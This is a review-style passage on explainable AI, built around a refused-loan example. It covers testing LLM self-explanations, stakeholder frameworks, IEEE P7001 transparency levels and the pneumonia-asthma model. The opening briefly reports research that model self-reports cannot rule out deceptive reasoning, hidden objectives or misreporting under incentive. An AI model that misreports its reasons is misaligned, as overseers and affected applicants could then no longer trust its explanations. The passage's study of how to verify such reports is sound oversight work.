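Barez and colleagues recommend using self-explanations to suggest hypotheses and to decide quickly which cases deserve investigation. They propose several ways to test these explanations. Suppose a model recommends refusing an applicant and gives a missed payment as the reason. The bank can remove the missed payment from the file and run the model again. It can also reword the question and check whether the reason stays the same, since rewording sometimes leads models to contradict themselves. Researchers who can inspect the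 model's internal workings can check whether other methods identify the same influence. They can also check whether the model's explanations are right more often when it expresses more confidence in them.

A claim that something had no influence is harder to accept than a claim that something did. To test the model's claim that the applicant's name played no part, the bank would have to rerun many applications under many names, because rerunning hers under another name tests only one case. Barez and colleagues conclude that a self-report can never rule out deceptive reasoning or a hidden objective. They also consider self-reports too weak to support formal guarantees, and less reliable when the model has a strong incentive to misreport.

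Outside checks take time and computing, which is one reason to ask the model itself. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) examined models that decide whether two database records refer to the same thing, as a credit agency must do before it adds a debt to someone's file. Their self-explanations were fluent and quick to produce but only weakly faithful. The words a model listed as important often did not match the changes it said would have altered its decision. Post-hoc methods were substantially more reliable but needed much more time and computing. The paper proposes Ellmer, which uses the self-explanation to guide where a post-hoc method searches first. This reduced the time and computing needed while preserving the quality of the explanations.

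A bank could likewise use the model to generate a possible reason for matching a debt to an applicant, then test that reason before relying on it in a refusal letter. If the system used several models, the bank would also have to check the records passed between them, because the model that wrote the letter may never have received the file with the mistake.

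## What each group needs an explanation to contain

Once a bank has tested its model's stated reason for a refusal, it can put that reason in a letter that the applicant can use. But a developer would learn little about the model from the same reason, and a regulator would learn nothing about how the bank treats its other customers. Researchers have therefore tried to work out what an explanation should contain from what its recipient needs. They group recipients differently and disagree about who counts as a stakeholder. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) applies the term only to people and organizations that use AI to provide a service but are not experts in AI, such as banks and policymakers.

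### Communities and roles

*Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) divides the people interested in explanations into four communities. Developers want to test and debug their applications, and theorists want to understand how neural networks work in general. Ethicists, a group that includes lawyers, journalists and politicians, want assurance that systems are fair and that someone is accountable for them. Users have to decide whether to act on an output, and may have to justify what they do.

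Preece and colleagues linked these motives to a distinction from software engineering. Verification means checking whether engineers built the system right, and validation means checking whether they built the right system. A loan model that calculates exactly what its developers intended passes verification, but it fails validation if it turns away people who would repay. Preece and colleagues suggest that developers and theorists focus on verification, so they want to see a model's inner workings. Users and ethicists care more about what the system does, and a post-hoc explanation, such as a comparison with similar cases, is often useful to them. Preece and colleagues acknowledge that this may be an overgeneralization.

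The users in this scheme vary widely. In an insurance company, they include the employee who operates the software, the director and the clients. A loan officer and a refused applicant would both be users, although only the officer can override the model.

*What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster et al., 2021) puts the officer and the applicant in separate classes. It distinguishes users, developers, affected parties, regulators, and the deployers who decide where to introduce a system. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) adopts these classes to connect explanation methods with the requirements of the EU's AI Act.

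Langer and colleagues also searched more than 100 publications for what people hope to gain from explanations, and listed 29 aims, including accuracy, fairness and legal compliance. Most of the publications claimed without testing that explanations would help. Where a publication did not say who had a particular aim, the researchers decided which class of people to assign it to, mostly by common sense.

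Their main contribution is a chain that connects an explanation to its purpose:

explanation method → information → understanding → satisfied need

The chain helps to locate a failure. If an applicant receives a chart of attributions and still cannot say why the bank refused her, the information has not produced understanding. A better chart will not help if she already understands that the bank counted someone else's debt against her but has nobody to report the mistake to.

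Langer and colleagues draw a distinction between a system having a desired property and someone knowing that it does. An explanation can help an applicant find out whether a model is fair, but someone still has to repair an unfair one. An explanation that shows users where a system fails can help them judge how far to trust it, but may also lead them to trust it less.

The situation affects each step of the chain. People want more understanding when the stakes are high or the outcome is bad for them, and they take in less when they are short of time. Langer and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations changed people's views of a decision's fairness only when the outcome had violated their expectations. An approved loan applicant may therefore need much less explanation than a rejected one.

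### Knowledge and goals instead of roles

Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, object to deriving people's needs from their roles. Doctors and patients might both count as "consumers" of a diagnostic model, but their medical knowledge differs so much that they probably need different explanations. People with different roles can also have the same need. Debugging is usually considered the developer's concern, yet a nurse may be the first to notice an error. Lawyers and activists may want to contest a decision as much as the person it affects does.

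Sorting people from novice to expert does not solve the problem, because a person can be an expert in one respect and a novice in another. Suresh and colleagues distinguish formal knowledge, learned from textbooks, from instrumental knowledge, gained by using tools, and personal knowledge, which comes from experience. Each kind can be about machine learning, the subject of the data, or the wider social setting. A rejected loan applicant may know nothing about neural networks or credit scoring but know better than anyone at the bank why she missed a payment.

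The framework describes needs separately, on three levels. Understanding and trust are the long-term goals. Below them are seven objectives, such as improving a model, complying with regulations, justifying an action and contesting a decision. People pursue these objectives through specific tasks, and one task can serve several of them. For example, checking how reliable a single prediction is helps a loan officer decide whether to follow it and an applicant argue against it.

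Suresh and colleagues consider an explanation of a loan decision incomplete if it leaves out the social setting. Their example is redlining, the past practice of denying loans to people in certain neighbourhoods, often because of race. Redlining can still affect the data a model learns from. It is reasonable to expect an audit to cover this context, but it is harder to provide in a letter to one applicant. The bank may not know whether redlining affected her record, and a general history of lending would not help her correct a mistake in it.

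### Levels of transparency for robots

The engineering association IEEE needed a scheme that an assessor could check. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the association's draft standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. The draft defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certification agencies, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. IEEE later ratified the standard, according to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023).

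For users of a robot, level 1 requires a manual and level 2 an interactive simulation. Level 3 requires a function that answers "why did you just do that?", and level 4 one that answers "what would you do if...?". The levels for accident investigators require records, starting with a recording of the robot's surroundings and progressing to a log of its sensor readings and commands, then its main decisions, and then the reasons for them. At level 5, the designers also provide tools for displaying the log.

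The appropriate level depends on the risks. Winfield and colleagues imagine a company that makes hospital cleaning robots. The company decides that users need only a manual and a visual guide, because lights and sounds can indicate the few things the robot does. Investigators need a log of the robot's decisions but not the reasons for them, since the robot has a limited range of behaviour and does not learn. Both groups would need a higher level for the robot that abandoned its commander's high-priority goal.

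An assessor only has to check whether a required feature is present. This makes the standard practical, but a robot could pass level 3 with answers that its users do not understand. Langer and colleagues' reasoning implies that someone would also have to test what users learned from those answers. The draft is also meant to cover loan recommendation systems, but a refused applicant does not fit well into any of the five groups, because the applicant neither operates the system nor merely stands near it.

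The four schemes differ most on whether a person's role determines what they need. Lawmakers have to use roles, because a law must specify who owes an explanation to whom. A person's knowledge and goals are a better guide to what the explanation should contain. *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (2022) points out that even people in the same group may differ on what makes transparency meaningful. The evidence for any of these schemes is thin. Suresh and colleagues tested theirs by classifying 58 papers, and Winfield and colleagues illustrated the draft standard with two fictional robots. Neither exercise could show that explanations designed this way serve people better.

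### The questions people ask

People who do not know what explanation software can produce may find it hard to ask for a particular kind of explanation. *How to choose an Explainability Method?* (2021) reports that some researchers therefore ask these people what they want to achieve, while others start from the questions these people have. Liao, Gruen and Miller took the second approach in *Questioning the AI* (2020). They listed questions that existing methods could answer and discussed the list with 20 designers and other practitioners at IBM, most of whom worked on different AI products.

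The list covers a model's training data, output, performance and overall logic, as well as five types of question about individual cases. For a refused loan, these might lead to the following answers:

| Question | What the answer has to contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Why? | The facts that led to this output | Your missed payment counted most against you. |
| Why not? | What separates this case from one with the expected output | Your colleague earns the same but has never missed a payment. |
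| What if? | The output for a change that the user chooses | With an income of 40,000, you would still have been refused. |
| How to be that? | Changes that would produce the desired output | With five years at your address, you would have been approved. |
| How to still be this? | Changes that would leave the output the same | You would have been refused at any income below 45,000. |

A method that answers one of these questions may not answer the others. In the researchers' classification, feature attributions for a single prediction answer only "why?". One designer had used LIME in a tool for managing clothing stock. LIME could show that a pair of jeans was unlikely to sell because of its boot cut, but not whether a skinny cut would sell better.

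The designers often ranked "why?" and "why not?" among the most important questions, and said users asked them mainly after a surprising result. Questions about training data and output tended to come up when people started using a system. The same person may therefore need different content in the first week and the tenth, which a fixed list of roles does not capture.

The explanation users needed also depended on what they planned to do with the answer. A designer of a supply-chain tool said that people need to know why a delivery will be late so they can decide what to do next. They can do nothing about bad weather, but a phone call might fix a smaller problem. A designer of a clinical tool reported that doctors disliked explanations of how the system had reached its recommendation. They wanted help with everything around the decision, such as evidence from the medical literature.

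To the researchers' surprise, the designers repeatedly ranked performance last. They hesitated to show accuracy figures because lay users might misread them or find that the figures didn't match their own experience of the system. "What if?" and "how to be that?" questions also ranked low, and users had asked only three questions of these kinds. Few commercial products offered such answers at the time, so users may not have known they could ask. Several designers saw uses for such answers once the researchers raised the possibility.

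The interviews produced 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the original categories. Of the other 46, the researchers set aside 22 as too specific to one product and used the rest to extend the list. The additions include questions about how the system changes over time, what its terms mean, and what results other people have had with it. These questions came through designers at a single company, so the list is better used as a starting point for interviewing users than as a substitute. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) turned the list into a design procedure. A team collects users' questions, uses them to choose explanation methods, and later evaluates the product against them. Liao and colleagues tried the procedure on a system that predicts adverse events in healthcare.

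### What the pneumonia model had learned

Developers want to know what the model has learned, which no explanation of a single case can fully show. The best-known example comes from a 1990s project to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project.

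The data covered 14,199 patients, with 46 facts about each, such as age, other illnesses and laboratory results. About 11 percent died. A neural network was the most accurate model. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it ranked their risk correctly 86 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for logistic regression.

Another team in the project had trained a program that learned if-then rules from the same data. One of its rules was that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. The physicians knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and they could explain the pattern. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that these patients died less often than others.

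The rule therefore described the data accurately. The data recorded what happened to patients with asthma after intensive treatment, while the hospitals wanted to know what would happen without it. A hospital that followed the model might have sent these patients home without the treatment that had kept their death rate low. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the danger, because the same pattern held in those records. In Preece and colleagues' terms, the model could pass verification and still fail validation.

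The neural network had almost certainly learned the same pattern, but nobody could read it to check. The researchers could have corrected for asthma, but they were more worried about similar patterns they did not know about. They therefore chose logistic regression over the network for use on patients, even though it was less accurate.

Caruana and colleagues later returned to the data with a model that they could both read and edit. It adds up a separate contribution from each fact, along with some contributions from pairs of facts:

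risk score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + ... + contributions from pairs

Training determines the shape of each function, so the effect of age can rise slowly and then steeply. Developers can draw each function as a graph. The new model was about as accurate as more complex ones. The graph for asthma showed the same reduction in risk, and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower it. An expert who spots such an error can remove or redraw that graph without changing the rest of the model. Deleting asthma from the data before training would be less safe, because the model could learn the same pattern from related facts, such as a patient's medication.

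An explanation of one patient's score might well not have revealed the problem. For an 85-year-old with asthma, low blood pressure and failing kidneys, a list of the three largest contributions would show age, blood pressure and kidney function, which all make medical sense. Asthma would lower the score slightly, but not enough to make the list. For a patient without asthma, the explanation would probably not include it at all. In a young patient with few other problems, asthma might appear as a reason for a low score. An attentive doctor could object, but would still not know whether the problem was limited to that patient or affected everyone with asthma.

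Developers could discover this by comparing explanations for many patients with asthma, in effect building a picture of the whole model from individual cases. But they would have to think of asthma first, whereas someone going through 46 graphs can notice an error that nobody suspected. That person also has to know medicine, because a developer without medical training might have seen nothing wrong with the asthma graph.

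### Who receives explanations in practice

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from some 30 organizations to find out who used explanations of individual predictions. The most common users were the engineers who had built the models, followed by subject experts such as loan officers and content moderators. Of the eight uses the paper lists in detail, five served engineers and none served the people the models made decisions about.

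One organization supplied explanations of credit models to banks. Before a model went into use, risk analysts used Shapley values to check that it relied on the same facts a person would. Loan officers could also see the values, and customer support staff could use them to answer questions. Applicants did not see them, though the organization hoped they eventually would.

Interviewees gave several reasons for keeping explanations inside the organization. The explanations often disagreed with expert judgement, sometimes because the model relied on coincidental patterns. Engineers can use such an explanation to find and repair a fault, but a company is reluctant to send it to a customer. Some methods were also too slow, including one that an insurer wanted to use to show drivers how it had priced similar people. The method finds the past cases that most influenced a prediction, but it kept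 selecting drivers who were unlike anyone else.

None of the interviewees reported using methods that explain a whole model, though some had studied them. Engineers were therefore debugging with explanations of single predictions, which could easily have missed the asthma pattern. The bank supplier planned to average its Shapley values over groups of applicants, which would give analysts a broader view.

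Most of the organizations already using explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit concerned with good practice, so they may have been more interested in explanations than a typical company. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) describes a later workshop where academics, lawyers, policymakers and people from industry tried to find a shared language for explaining models to outsiders.

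The survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues suggests that debugging was still a common use of explanations in 2026. But the respondents were researchers and practitioners, so their answers are little evidence of how many refused applicants receive a useful explanation. Since Bhatt and colleagues conducted their interviews, European law has also given companies stronger reasons to explain decisions to customers.

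### Five explanations of one refusal

Each group needs different information in an explanation of the refused loan, as the table below shows. In the table, an auditor tests the bank's model, either as an employee or from outside, and a regulator decides whether the bank has obeyed the law.

| Person | Question | Content | Level of detail | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Is this refusal correct, and what can I do about it? | The true main reasons, the data about her, the changes that would lead to approval, and how to object | A few reasons in plain words, with the chance to ask more | She finds an error placed in her file, or chooses a change that does lead to approval |
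| Loan officer | Should I follow this recommendation? | How uncertain the model is, whether the case is unusual, and reasons that the officer can check | Brief for ordinary cases, fuller for unusual ones | The officer follows correct recommendations and overrides wrong ones |
| Developer | What has the model learned, and where does it fail? | The effect of each input across all applicants, errors by type of case, and the origin of the data | As complete as possible | The developer finds planted faults, and the repaired model works better in use |
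| Auditor | Does the model treat groups differently, and is it stable? | Decisions and repayments by group, and access to run the model on altered applications | Complete, but confidential | The auditor detects a planted bias without relying on the bank's own description |
| Regulator | Does the bank obey the law, and who is responsible if it does not? | The model's purpose, the audit results, and evidence that refusal letters match the model | A summary of the whole system, with the power to demand records | The regulator can tell banks that comply from those that do not, and can say who must correct a fault |

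The auditor's work may begin before the bank refuses anyone. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) describes risk analysts who challenge a model before approving it for use. Financial companies told Bhatt and colleagues that they wanted to change a model's inputs slightly and see how much the output changed, since a large jump can be a sign that the model is unstable.

The tests of a successful explanation differ between groups as much as the content does. A letter that helps an applicant find a mistake succeeds even if she learns nothing about the model, but a developer can't use the same letter to repair anything. None of these tests measures whether people liked the explanation or trusted the system more. A bank can easily measure both, but the trust experiments showed that neither indicates whether people make better decisions.

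### Where the needs conflict

The bank wants to keep secret much of the information that developers and auditors need. Designers told Liao and colleagues that protecting proprietary data and worries about legal exposure limited what they could explain. Explanations can also reveal other people's data. Showing the files of similar past applicants may be a good way to explain a decision to a loan officer, who is allowed to see them, but the bank could not show those files to the applicant. The bank can resolve part of this conflict by giving complete access to an auditor bound by confidentiality and a shorter account to the applicant. The applicant then depends on the auditor to find whatever the shorter account leaves out.

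A full explanation can sometimes defeat the purpose of a system. Langer and colleagues give the example of a test for selecting employees. A candidate with a low score may want to know why, but a full answer could help later candidates cheat. They conclude that not every wish for an explanation is justified, and that moral and legal considerations must determine which ones are. The case for secrecy is weaker when a lender refuses a loan over a missed payment, because the obvious way for applicants to use that information is to pay on time.

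Simplicity also conflicts with faithfulness. *Explainable AI, but explainable to whom?* (2021) observes that an accurate description of how a model produced its output may still be incomprehensible to people who know little about AI. If the effect of a missed payment depends on forty other facts, the explanation "you missed a payment" is easy to understand but incomplete. It is still acceptable if the application would have been approved without the missed payment, but otherwise it is misleading.

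Loan officers and doctors must also weigh detail against time. A designer of a medical imaging product told Liao and colleagues that every additional explanation interrupted doctors' work, and that doctors cared most about avoiding interruptions. Showing the details only for unusual cases would reduce the problem, if the software can recognize them.

The organization that introduces a system may also want something different from an explanation than the people who use the system or are affected by it. Langer and colleagues describe one of their earlier experiments, in which extra information about an automated hiring system made it seem more transparent but less acceptable. A company that judged explanations by whether they made people accept the system would have removed the information, even though a candidate with good reason to object to the system would have wanted it.

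Preece and colleagues suggest meeting different needs with a single explanation in three connected layers. The bottom layer traces the output to the model's internal states, mainly for developers and theorists. The middle layer shows why the output makes sense, and the top layer gives evidence that the system behaves properly in general. For a program that recognizes wildlife, the bottom layer might highlight the parts of a photograph that led to the label "gorilla". The middle layer would identify those parts as features of a gorilla, and the top layer would show that the program does not give this label to pictures of people.

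For the loan, the layers could be a record of the calculation, the main reasons in words, and the results of an audit. The applicant would start with the reasons and an auditor with the record. The layers make it harder to give two people contradictory accounts, because both accounts have to be consistent with the same record. This works only if the record is sound, and Preece and colleagues themselves warn that many methods for highlighting influential inputs are unstable or unreliable.

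### Telling people what they want to hear

One objection to calling an explanation good whenever it meets its recipient's needs is that a bank could tell a worried applicant something comforting and a regulator something respectable, and both explanations would count as good even if neither were true. Research on stakeholders gives this objection some support. Langer and colleagues include user satisfaction, confidence and acceptance in their list, and a false explanation can increase all three. The diet app's empty explanations had a similar effect.

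The usual reply is that every version must be faithful. The bank may change the wording, detail and choice of reasons, but it may not give anyone a reason that played no part in the decision. IEEE's draft standard includes this limit in its definition of transparency, which requires information to suit the recipient and to be honest. Winfield and colleagues take honesty to exclude anything false or deceptive. The chain from explanation to need leads to a similar conclusion, because a comforting falsehood may satisfy the applicant but does not help her understand the system.

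Even when its explanation must be faithful, the bank still has to choose which of several true reasons to give, as the choice among counterfactuals showed. Winfield and colleagues report that the group drafting the standard disagreed about whether a system should put information into context for its audience, because doing so adds an interpretation that may be biased. A raw log avoids adding one, but few applicants could read it.

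The bank's choice of reasons therefore needs a rule, such as the American requirement to give the principal ones. Letting applicants test changes they choose themselves further reduces the bank's control over that choice. An auditor can also compare each letter in a sample of refusals with the record of the calculation, and check whether the bank regularly leaves out the same kind of reason.
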